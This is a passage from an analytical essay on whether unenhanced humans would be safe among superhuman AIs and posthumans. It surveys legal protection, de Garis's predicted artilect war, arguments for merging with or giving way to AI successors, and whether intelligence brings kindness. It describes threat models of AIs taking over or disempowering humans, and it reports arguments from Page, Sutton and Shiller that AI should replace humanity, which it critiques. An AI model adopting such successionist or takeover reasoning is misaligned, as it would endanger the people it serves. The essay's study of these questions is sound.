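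The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superhuman AI, makes a similar objection in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and AIs might likewise rob humans and still trust one another. They might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, and then they wouldn't need to judge a partner by how it treated humans. The supplement describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running across a board. It predicts that the people would soon hold almost all the power despite these laws.

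Assadi partly answers these objections. Humans, unlike hens, can talk and make agreements. He also doubts that AIs could remove all mistrust by inspecting one another, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. And Amazon doesn't take the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better than he is at coordinating people and money.

The ice cream seller's government is stronger than Amazon and would take his side. Humans among posthumans would have equivalent protection only if enough of the strong regarded an attack on humans as an attack on the law. That could happen, but the example doesn't show that it would.

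Humans could also draw the dangerous line themselves by denying the newcomers legal rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma under present law, in which each side does better by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as corporations can. Hanson had already warned against treating uploads as property, and Hughes's idea of personhood would also include posthumans in the legal system. Beings who owned property under a shared legal system would risk losing it if that system collapsed.

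Assadi says that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour, which they might not if they could copy their own workers cheaply. His own version requires only that AIs continue to fear for their property.

### How large a gap, and how fast a change

Humanity+ makes an exception for the case where someone creates, or becomes, a being that could take over the planet, alone or with a few others like it. It doesn't claim that institutions could restrain such a being. It says that the creator would be obliged to make sure the being had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. It also says that anyone who wanted to launch a superintelligence should first have to make a strong case that doing so would be safer than the alternatives.

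The law could help here only before the being existed, while the authorities could still arrest its creator or shut down the project. After that, human safety would depend on the being's character, so in this case Humanity+ does have to rely on kindness.

A very large gap in ability would not necessarily be fatal to humans by itself. Grace argues that it doesn't matter if many people are powerless, as long as so many powerful beings uphold the law that organising a majority against it is hard. A million posthumans, each a thousand times as capable as a human, might be safer for humans to live alongside than three with as much power as everyone else combined, because the three would only have to agree with one another to act against the law. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it is hard to predict whether there would be many competing AIs at all, since one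 might get far ahead of the rest or several might merge.

The gap would still matter in court. People who don't realise they have been cheated won't complain, and a judge whose thinking they can't follow could also deceive them. Humans would need advocates who understood posthuman affairs and whose loyalty humans could check. Slightly enhanced people could do this work as long as there was still a continuum between humans and posthumans.

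Hanson requires robots to gain power gradually, peacefully and lawfully. The pace determines how long others have to respond to a group that is pulling ahead. Suppose a group holds a tenth of all power and everyone else's power stays constant. If the group's power doubles every twenty years, it will take about sixty-three years to match everyone else combined, which is long enough for others to pass laws, break up monopolies or catch up. If its power doubles every year, it will take a little over three years, which is too soon for a legislature that needs five years to agree on a response.

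Assadi also thinks AI property rights would help more if AI advanced slowly. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent. In such an explosion, AIs would improve their own software at an accelerating pace while the supply of computer chips stayed fixed. He therefore expects AIs to work alongside humans and build up property under human law for a long time. If he is wrong about the pace, the strongest AIs could overtake human institutions before those AIs had much property to lose.

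## The views that humans should join their successors or give way to them

Laws or kindness would protect unenhanced humans only while their more powerful successors remained willing to obey the laws or be kind. Some writers would rather not depend on that willingness, and advise people to join the successors and share their power. Others accept that successors will replace humanity, because they think the successors would be worth more than humans or would carry on what matters about humanity. If either answer worked, the successors' benevolence would matter much less.

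### Cosmists, Cyborgists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, expected the main political question of the twenty-first century to be whether humans or machines would dominate the planet. He headed a group in Kyoto that was trying to build artificial brains. He called these machines artilects, short for artificial intellects, and thought they would redesign themselves until humans seemed to them as mice seem to us. He expected people to split over whether to allow this. One side would want to build artilects and let them evolve freely. He called this side the Cosmists because he thought artilects would probably leave for other stars. Their opponents would want humans to stay dominant on Earth.

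De Garis calls these opponents Terrans in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper with the same title as his 2005 book. He adds a third camp, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Danaylov (2012) calls them Cyborgists in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, which is clearer, since most people with implants don't want to become artilects.

The Cosmists' case is partly religious in feeling, because building artilects would give them the awe they no longer find in traditional religion. A human being lives about eighty years in a universe billions of years old, and Cosmists want to make something that could explore and understand all of it. They also argue that nobody could stop the project, because curiosity is part of human nature, robot makers would become the world's largest industry, and neither the Chinese nor the American military could let the other get ahead.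 These are reasons to expect artilects, but they don't show that anyone should want them.

The Cyborgists want to become gods themselves rather than watch other people build them. Some also argue that their plan would keep the peace, because if everybody became an artilect, there would be no humans left for artilects to threaten. De Garis thinks it would have the opposite effect. By his figures, a human brain processes at most about 10^16 bits a second, and a hand-held artilect could process 10^40. If someone added such a device to their brain, the original brain would do about one part in a trillion trillion of the processing. He grants that raw speed isn't intelligence, but thinks Terrans would see little difference between such a person and an artilect. He expects that Terrans would attack sooner if they met more Cyborgists in daily life.

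### Why the Terrans would strike first

The Terrans' fear comes from the way artilects would improve themselves. In his 1990 paper, de Garis expects them to experiment on their own structure and keep whatever works. Humans would not be clever enough to predict the results. One experiment might remove an artilect's sympathy for people, and during a shortage of materials it might then decide to get rid of the inferior species that consumes the most. He points out that humans kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms. De Garis thinks Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would not help, because such rules don't suit machines that make random changes to themselves.

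He never estimates how likely extermination is, and he thinks artilects might well ignore humans and leave. He assumes only that nobody could rule extermination out, that artilects would find it easy, and that humans would have limited time to prevent it. Once artilects existed, it would be too late to fight them, so the Terrans would have to kill the Cosmists and Cyborgists first.

The dispute between Cosmists and Terrans is harder to settle than an ordinary arms race, in which two countries can sometimes reassure each other with promises and inspections. Even a Cosmist who sincerely promised that artilects would be harmless could not bind a machine that later rewrote itself, so the Terrans would have little reason to accept the promise.

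In the war he predicts, people begin by assassinating the heads of brain-building companies and sabotaging robot factories. The Terrans then seize a world government, which he thinks will probably exist by the middle of the century, and try to kill the Cosmists and Cyborgists in a global purge. The Cosmists, who have been following the Terrans' arguments, have weapons ready, and billions of people die.

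The Terrans justify the purge by weighing a few million Cosmist deaths against the survival of billions. Suppose that eight billion people are alive and the purge would kill five million. Counting only those lives, the purge would save more people than it killed if it removed a risk of extermination greater than about 1 in 1,600. But if the Cosmists fought back and the war killed four billion, the risk would have to be above one in two. If some Cosmists also escaped and kept building, so that the survivors still faced half the original risk, it would have to be above two in three. Terrans who also counted future generations would attack at a lower risk. Still, their argument is much stronger if they expect to win quickly, and de Garis predicts that they would not win quickly.

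He reaches the figure of billions by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. It shows about 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. If deaths kept growing at the average rate between the first and last of these, a major war in 2090 would kill about nine billion people, more than are alive today. A trend based on three wars is weak evidence, and we could only use it to estimate how deadly a great war might be, not to predict whether anyone will start one.

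His evidence for the split is also weak. He usually asks his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and the votes fall between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend lectures about godlike machines are unlikely to be representative of humanity. He also says that most people, himself included, feel torn about the question, and people who feel torn would be unlikely to fight a war of extermination over it.

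The prospect of a world government also weakens the forecast. In 1990 de Garis thought that a ban on artilects would need a world state to enforce it, and that one was unlikely to exist in time. By 2008 he expected one that the Terrans could seize. But a world government could inspect laboratories and arrest people who broke a ban, without a purge, and there would be no rival armies racing to build artilects first. His earlier paper also suggested sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build artilects at their own risk, though some Terrans would fear that the artilects might come back.

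The war is not inevitable, then, but the danger he describes is real. It would come from frightened, unenhanced humans before any posthuman existed. People who announced that they were about to become far more powerful than everyone else could get themselves and many bystanders killed, even if they meant to behave kindly afterwards.

### Joining the successors

Warwick advises people who don't want to end up like cows to upgrade. Elon Musk, a founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, has similarly argued that people will need to merge with AI to avoid becoming irrelevant. The advice is attractive because people who could vote, sue and fight on equal terms with the successors wouldn't need their goodwill.

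Present technology offers nothing like this. In trials, people with paralysis have used brain implants to move a cursor, type and play computer games by intending to move, and researchers have turned the brain signals of people who cannot speak into text or a synthetic voice. These devices partly restore abilities that most people already have, and they are far from letting anyone think jointly with a machine or keep up with one. Embryo selection changes even less in each person. Couples who use IVF can pay companies to rank their embryos by genetic scores for disease risk and, at some firms, for predicted intelligence, but they are choosing among a few children they might have had anyway. Even if selection added five IQ points per generation and the gains never shrank, which is optimistic, adding 100 points would take twenty generations, or about 500 years.

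If the technology did arrive, it would protect only the people who joined. Danaylov reports that de Garis expects a sizeable proportion of humanity to refuse. Others could not afford it, and some, such as small children and people with severe dementia, could not consent. If half the world's population joined in the first decade and half of the remainder in each decade after that, about 3 per cent would still be unenhanced after fifty years. That is 250 million people out of eight billion, more than the population of Brazil. They would need kindness or law as much as ever, but they would have fewer allies, because each person who joined would mean one fewer unenhanced voter, worker or soldier. Many of the later joiners would upgrade mainly because staying unenhanced had become dangerous.

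Joining might not make people safe from others who have joined. Suppose everyone who joins improves by 20 per cent a year. Someone who joins ten years after the first people will always have about a sixth of their ability. If more able beings also improved faster, the latecomer would fall further behind every year. Moravec expected his Exes to eat people who left Earth too late, even though those people would all have followed his version of Warwick's advice.

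Latecomers might not stay behind, because they could start with the newest implants, just as someone who buys a first telephone today gets a far better one than the early buyers had. That would close the gap if the early joiners' advantage lay in their equipment, but it would do much less if they had used their head start to acquire land, copies of themselves and powerful friends. Late joiners would then be weaker members of the superior civilisation, and would still want to know how its stronger members treated weaker ones.

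It is also unclear who would enjoy the safety. In *Technological Transcendence*, Blake asks whether a human can rationally choose to become a different sort of being, a doubt he takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. If someone is courageous and loyal, and these traits are not virtues in a cyborg, then a cyborg's life might mean nothing to the person who has to choose it. Blake replies with an argument from Richard Volkman, who holds that trying to become greater than we are is part of human nature. If Volkman is right, human nature can itself give people reasons to become another kind of being.

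Volkman's argument works for someone who wants to be greater, but it is less help to someone who wants to be safe. A woman might upgrade so that she can protect her elderly parents among powerful strangers. If the being she becomes no longer cares about them, her plan has failed, however well that being's own life goes. Each further upgrade would add to the risk that she stops caring. If she instead uploads by having a machine scan her brain without destroying it and run the copy, the copy may be safe, but she will still be in her original body and no safer than before.

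Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) criticises people who accept that AI will replace humans but say that "we" will have to improve to survive. It argues that improving in this way is much the same as being replaced. The claim seems too strong for small changes, since a woman with a better memory is still the same woman. It is more plausible for the Cyborgist whose original brain does one part in a trillion trillion of the work.

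### Accepting replacement

Some people would not mind if AI replaced humanity. The writer David A. Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics" in a *Wall Street Journal* essay, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Price as saying that this is a niche position with some influential believers. His example is Larry Page, a founder of Google, who reportedly argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that people should leave digital minds unrestrained and let the best ones win. But such a contest would select the minds that were best at winning, and those minds might have few other strengths.

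The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a fuller argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He considers succession to AI or to augmented humans inevitable, for four reasons. No government or organisation runs the world from a single point of view. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

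Sutton also encourages people to feel good about this succession. Humans have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so he thinks building new ones would be a great success. Until now, he says, living things have mostly reproduced without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and design others. He ranks this change with the formation of stars, planets and life. He says people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. He thinks humanity's record is pretty bad, which makes him open to change, and he warns against feeling entitled to a good future because we were here first.

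Patel accepts all four steps, but he doesn't think kinship should reassure anyone. The Nazis were human too, he says, and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He adds that someone who disliked the tsar could still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. He would rather treat AIs as parents treat their children. Parents don't plan their children's careers, but they try to give them enough integrity to be honest and refuse to do harm. When Sutton asks whether everyone could agree on any values, Patel doubts it but says parents manage to educate their children anyway.

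Sutton adds that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his first step, because if nobody has enough authority to stop succession, it is unclear who could ensure that it was voluntary. His argument also concerns only who will end up with power. Even if all four steps are correct, the successors could be wonderful or dreadful, as he acknowledges.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures can have the planet's resources. Shiller says we may soon be able to create creatures with whatever traits we choose, including traits that would give them better lives than ours. He argues that if we can make the world much better for future generations while sacrificing comparatively little ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.

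Shiller's conclusion depends on the creatures having experiences. If they had none, nobody would enjoy the better lives for which humanity had died out. The conclusion also depends on humans using resources that the creatures would need. Very little of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so artificial creatures elsewhere in the solar system could use nearly all of it while humans stayed on Earth. Human extinction would then add very little to total wellbeing, and it would prevent every human life that would otherwise have followed.

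Others offer human misery as the reason. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, quotes Gregory Paul and Earl Cox's summary of the human dilemma: "First we suffer, then we die." Misery makes some sense as a reason for a person to become a machine, but it is a much stranger reason to make way for one, since the people who were suffering would not benefit.

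*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) presents the case for giving way to AI, then rejects it. If AI were better than people at almost everything, resisting it could look like parochial selfishness, especially when humans have created plenty for some and injustice and suffering for many. The paper answers that humans should not abdicate their responsibilities. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about humanity's record, because people who have made a mess usually have a duty to clean it up. The successors also have no record to compare with ours.

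Opponents of succession also doubt that its supporters can say what the successors would have more of than humans. Supporters often name something abstract, such as intelligence or complexity. But by one mathematical measure, a long string of random digits is about as complex as anything of its length can be, which suggests that complexity alone is not what people value. When people say they value humanity, they usually mean particular things, such as friendship, jokes and their own grandchildren, and an abstract word can leave out most of these. Supporters can reply that humans ten thousand years from now might share few of our tastes either, so it is arbitrary to favour them over machines. This is a fair point about the distant future, but it is a much weaker reply to parents who want the children they have now to grow up.

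Someone could also want AIs to take charge without wanting humans to disappear. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. (An aligned AI is roughly one that has the aims its makers intended.) It argues that these AIs should be philosophically reflective, with values that shift as they think. This is appealing because people have often been wrong about morality, and a better thinker might correct them. But people who handed over these decisions would be relying on the AIs completely, and an AI that kept reflecting might come to agree with Shiller.

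*The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why ideas like these spread and sets aside whether they are true. Explaining why an idea spreads does not refute it. People who build AI may take comfort in thinking that even the worst outcome would be fine, but people with grandchildren have just as strong a motive to believe the opposite.

### The people alive at the time

Philosophers who write about extinction distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Most of the case for succession concerns the state, specifically whether a future full of successors would be better than one full of humans. Someone could believe it would be better and still think the way it came about was an atrocity. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks whether extinction would be bad if a superintelligence with the wrong values caused it. In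 that case the successors might not carry on anything people cared about, so the state could be as bad as the process.

Page, Sutton and Shiller are discussing a world in which people are still alive and mostly want to go on living. If humanity were instead already dying out, perhaps from an incurable virus, artificial successors would take nothing from anyone, and making them might be like leaving a will.

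The Terrans have a good answer to anyone who would accept replacement on everyone's behalf. They call the Cosmists supremely selfish, because building artilects would risk the Terrans' lives as well as the Cosmists' own. A person may decide to have no children, or to take a dangerous job, but she isn't entitled to decide for her neighbours. A vote would not settle the matter either. If the whole world were de Garis's audience and voted 60/40 to build artilects, more than three billion people would still have voted against taking the risk.

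In the gentlest kind of replacement, people would agree to stop having children, live out their lives in comfort and leave the Earth to their successors. But the youngest of them might live for another hundred years, and the successors would have to keep the agreement throughout. If there were a 0.5 per cent chance each year that the successors broke it, the chance that they kept it for the whole century would be about 61 per cent. By then the last people would be very old, with no younger humans to look after them, and would depend on the successors for food and medicine.

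## Does greater intelligence bring greater kindness, and can kindness be added?

The last, very old people in a world of successors could not force anyone to bring them food, so they would have to hope that their carers were kind. It would be convenient if kindness came with intelligence, because people who enhance themselves will probably want to be more intelligent anyway, and nobody would have to arrange for them to be kinder. Many people seem to expect something like this of machines. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that more intelligent machines will also be safer and more moral, and argue that intelligence alone cannot remove the danger.

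If intelligence doesn't make enhanced people kinder either, someone would have to add the kindness on purpose, and would need a method that worked.

### Feeling another person's pain

The philosopher David Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, argues that a complete intelligence would have to care about others. He begins with the objection that some sociopaths score well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care.

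Pearce replies that the sociopath knows less than he seems to. He can report that his victim is in pain, and perhaps name the nerves involved, but he has no accurate idea of what her pain feels like. If he did, he would feel it too and want it to stop, just as he would want his own pain to stop. On this view, cruelty is partly ignorance. *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) similarly claims that what it is like to be someone else is as much a property of the natural world as the mass of an electron, so understanding all of nature requires understanding that too.

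A few people have mirror-touch synaesthesia, and may feel a stab of pain in their own finger when they see someone else cut theirs. Pearce would like to engineer a much more general version, which he thinks would make deliberate unfriendliness biologically impossible. He also thinks selfishness depends on a factual mistake. In his view, each of us experiences the world as if we were at its centre because evolution favoured creatures who did. A mind that corrected this mistake would have no reason to count its own pain for more than anyone else's.

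Pearce calls a mind with this kind of understanding a full-spectrum superintelligence. In *biointelligence explosion*, the longer work that the 2019 text comes from, he lists six abilities it would need, including reading other minds and telling what matters from what doesn't. IQ tests measure only one of the six, the rule-following reasoning used in mathematics. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he calls the tests "mind-blind" because they leave out the social skill that he thinks made humans so successful.

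Pearce's conclusion therefore follows almost directly from his definition. A mind that doesn't feel other people's pain isn't full-spectrum, however good it is at engineering or war. Pearce accepts that such minds could exist, and imagines an unfeeling machine that converts the world's matter into bliss or agony without knowing what either is. A reply in the comments under the 2019 text grants that such a mind could take over the world. Unenhanced humans would therefore need to know which kind of intelligence their successors had chosen. Someone who enhances herself to design rockets has little reason to gain the ability to feel strangers' pain, and some reason to avoid it.

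Pearce gives a practical reason to want the ability to understand other minds: a being without it could be outwitted by people who had it. But a being can understand what others feel without sharing the feeling, as a con man can know what a widow hopes for and not share her grief when her money is gone.

G Gordon Worley III, a reader of the 2019 text, also doubts the argument because he thinks it assumes that a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, by reusing the machinery with which it understands itself. A mind with a separate system for predicting other people might predict them very well and feel nothing. Posthumans who started with human brains would have the shared machinery, at least until they replaced it, so Pearce's argument applies better to them than to wholly artificial minds. Pearce would probably agree, since he doubts that digital computers can be conscious,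 though few AI researchers accept his reasons.

Feeling someone's pain also doesn't guarantee that a person will help. A man who can't bear the sight of blood may help an injured cyclist or may cross the road to avoid him, and a posthuman who could edit its own senses would find it easier to avoid the sight. Pearce himself expects that if ordinary people could read one another's minds, most relationships would break down in bitterness, because so many of our thoughts about each other are unkind.

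He also does not claim that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be fond of humans in particular. It would feel the suffering of hens and pigs too, and he finds it unclear how it could want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living as they do now.

### Reasoning towards moral truth

Someone could also hope that posthumans would treat humans well because they had worked out that they ought to, much as they might work out a theorem. Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, suggests something close to this when he says that more intelligence helps agents to understand the world, including ethics, and to form better goals. The full argument needs four premises:

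1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. Greater intelligence finds these truths.
3. Finding them moves a being to act on them.
4. They require good treatment of unenhanced humans.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent.

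Many philosophers are moral realists, meaning they think there are objective moral facts. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards the opposite view. One common reason to doubt moral realism is that people disagree so much about morality. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* sets out the thesis that moral realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist even among rational people who were open to evidence and knew all the other relevant facts. Nobody has assembled such people, so we can't tell which disagreements would persist.

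If there are no such truths, intelligent beings might still agree, but it is hard to see why they would. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to walking. People who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. People today may broadly agree about health and freedom only because nobody has taken moral reflection very far yet. Forethought expects moral views to diverge further if some people stay human, others become posthuman and others upload themselves and rewrite their own minds.

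If there are moral truths, greater intelligence may help in finding them, since a better reasoner may well be better at moral reasoning too. Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the ethics of scientists have varied widely. He counts Darwin among the humanitarians and Newton among the vindictive, and his examples of real evil include Philipp Lenard, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who became a committed Nazi. These examples are weak evidence because nobody chose them at random, and because many of the best scientists in Germany were Jewish, so their opposition to Hitler can be explained without reference to their intelligence.

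A very intelligent being might also prefer not to think about moral questions. Forethought points out that if moral beliefs strongly motivate people, anyone who is comfortable has a reason to avoid acquiring new ones, which may explain why people dislike lectures about how much they should give to charity. Posthumans living well on land that humans needed would have the same reason to avoid such questions.

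The weakest part of the argument is probably the idea that finding moral truths would move a being to act on them. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation. By Dung's figures, about 41 per cent of metaethicists lean towards internalism and 45 per cent lean against it. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would hold both views. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

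Dung argues that even internalism wouldn't help. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give good advice, but have no inclination to follow any of it. An internalist would say that she isn't making real moral judgements when she says that killing is wrong, only using the words. But this only affects what we call her state of mind and doesn't make her any less dangerous. A posthuman could likewise say the right things about how to treat humans and then clear them off their land, even if an internalist would deny that it had meant what it said.

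*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 2014), a survey of American academics, provides a little evidence here. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not significantly different from the rate among the other professors. Many of the ethicists had reached a moral conclusion that seemed to have little effect on what they ate.

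People may also not want moral reflection to change what they do. Forethought gives the example of someone buying their partner a birthday present who suspects that, after endless reflection, they would conclude that the money should go to strangers. Most people would buy the present anyway. Posthumans could be just as attached to what matters to them, and might put it ahead of helping humans.

Finally, successors who found the moral truth and obeyed it would protect unenhanced humans only if it required them to, and the successors' own interests might carry more moral weight than those of humans.

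### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something a being wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A being with great skill at these could use it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. As Dung points out, it could also understand ethics perfectly well and not care what it ought to do.

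Bostrom's thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a being that had discovered its duty would still need to want to do it. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate to some degree, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them. A being might also be extremely intelligent in Bostrom's sense but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts.

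Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he doesn't care about what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but the man could still plan brilliantly around his preferences, presumably by scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays.

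Armstrong thinks the thesis is false if taken literally, because a being whose goal was to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He defends a narrower version that excludes goals about the being's own intelligence and goals too complicated for it to handle. To reject even this version, he says, we would have to accept the implausible claim that there is some goal no efficient machine could pursue, even if a rich society badly wanted to build one and had a million years to try.

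However, the thesis is about what is possible, and it would be true even if nearly all intelligent beings were kind. It is a good answer to Pearce or Özkural if they are offering a guarantee, but it is not evidence that posthumans would be cruel or indifferent.

We also learn less from it about beings that began as humans than about machines. Someone who builds a machine may be able to choose its goals fairly freely. Dung gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system gets a numerical reward for some results and not for others. Programmers can train such a system to become very good at earning almost any reward. Humans don't acquire their goals this way, and they often reconsider them, so Dung allows that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI but not in people. He also cites the philosopher Peter Railton, who infers from the mental deficits of psychopaths that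 people may need some of the same abilities to learn moral values as to learn other things about the world.

Bostrom also thinks a human origin makes a being easier to predict. An upload might inherit the original person's motives and keep some of them after further enhancement, though he warns that copying or upgrading could corrupt them. He describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. But human minds still vary widely. Armstrong's list of human types includes religious saints, serial killers, and the many people who used to enjoy watching torture and executions.

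A woman who became a posthuman would be much more likely to care about humans than a mind with randomly chosen goals, because of the character she started with, not the intelligence she added. A cruel man with the same improvements might stay cruel for the same reason. If so, unenhanced humans would have a strong interest in who was enhanced first, and they might not choose the people most eager for power.

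### What studies of people have found

Researchers can't test posthumans, but they can check whether more intelligent people behave better. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of conflict that Salib and Goldstein expect between humans and AIs under present law. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting in a single round, but if the two will meet again, the other may respond by refusing to cooperate.

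Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. There were 36 of them, according to *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2017), a blog post about his paper. Jones compared each university's average score on the SAT, an entrance test, with how often its students cooperated. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in the average score. According to an Econlib summary, students at the best schools cooperated about 15 per cent more often than typical college students.

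These are averages for whole universities, which differ in more than test scores. Students at a selective university may be richer, or trust one another more because they expect to meet again. In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018) avoided much of this problem by forming two groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar. The groups cooperated about equally often at first, but as the games went on, cooperation rose to almost 100 per cent in the more intelligent group and fell in the other.

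The players' strategies also differed. A blog post on an earlier version, *cooperative smarts* (2015), quotes estimates that more than half the time the less intelligent players followed the strategy of always defecting, while the more intelligent ones hardly ever did. The more intelligent players mostly used either "tit for tat", in which a player copies the other's previous move, or "grim", in which a player cooperates until the other defects once and then never cooperates again. Both strategies reward good behaviour and punish bad, and they work only between players who can hurt each other.

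When Proto and colleagues made it less likely that a game would continue, the difference between the groups disappeared. We should expect this if intelligent people cooperate because they can see that it benefits them. In the game above, a player who defects against a partner using the grim strategy gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in every later one. If the chance of another round is always 75 per cent, the player can expect three more rounds and so a loss of 6 points. If the chance is 25 per cent, the expected loss is only about two-thirds of a point, and defecting is the better choice.

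The published version, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), also sorted people by agreeableness, the personality trait that includes kindness and consideration. Groups of agreeable people cooperated more at first, but the effect was temporary, whereas the effect of intelligence lasted. If cooperation in these games mainly reflected concern for the other player, we would expect the agreeable groups to have kept their lead.

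If one player can't punish the other and has to cooperate whatever happens, the other earns 5 points a round by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, for as long as the game lasts. A more intelligent player will notice this sooner. Unenhanced humans facing a much stronger civilisation would be in roughly the position of the player who can't punish, so they can learn very little from the results of repeated games between equals.

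A follow-up experiment by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), comes a little closer to the case of unequal neighbours because it mixed people of higher and lower intelligence, though all of them could still retaliate. The less intelligent players earned more in mixed groups than among themselves, but the more intelligent players used harsher strategies in mixed groups than among themselves.

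Games played only once give conflicting results. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports a single-round experiment whose result is in the title. The suggested explanation is that intelligent people are more likely to understand why defecting pays in such an artificial setting. But Jones describes an experiment at a truck-driving school in which one trainee could send money to another, unseen trainee and hope to get some back. Trainees with higher IQs sent more, although the recipient didn't have to return any. They may have been more generous, or just better at guessing that most people return something.

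Studies of how people treat those who can't retaliate are more useful here, and they slightly favour the hopeful view. *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Catharine Gale and colleagues, 2007) followed 8,170 people born in Britain in 1970 who had taken an IQ test at ten. By thirty, 4.5 per cent said they were vegetarian. An extra 15 IQ points went with 38 per cent higher odds of being vegetarian, or 20 per cent higher after the researchers allowed for sex, social class and education. Animals can't reward people for sparing them, so this could be evidence of concern for the powerless. But the study didn't ask people why they were vegetarian, and some may have chosen it for their health. About a third of the self-described vegetarians also ate fish or chicken.

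Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in a much larger survey, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. They asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries how willing they were to give to good causes without getting anything in return, and how much of an imaginary windfall they would donate. People who rated themselves better at mathematics described themselves as more generous, but also as more willing to take revenge. These results rely on self-reports, and people who exaggerate their mathematical ability may also exaggerate their generosity.

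Even if intelligence does make people kinder to the powerless, the effect is small, and we can't assume it would continue in posthumans. IQ scores rank people against other people, so they have no meaning at levels nobody reaches. If the odds of being vegetarian kept rising by a fifth for every 15 points, half of all people would be vegetarian at an IQ of about 350, where there is nobody to rank. The people in these studies, whatever their intelligence, had much the same kind of brain, and nearly all of them had grown up depending on other people who taught them how to behave. Any of these things might explain the link between intelligence and kindness, and posthumans might have none of them. The trend could also reverse outside the range where anyone has observed it.

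### Why some philosophers want to add kindness

If greater intelligence doesn't bring greater kindness, perhaps people could enhance kindness directly. Philosophers call this moral enhancement, which means using biological or technical methods to make people treat others better. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) that moral enhancement is urgent because making people cleverer without making them better would be dangerous.

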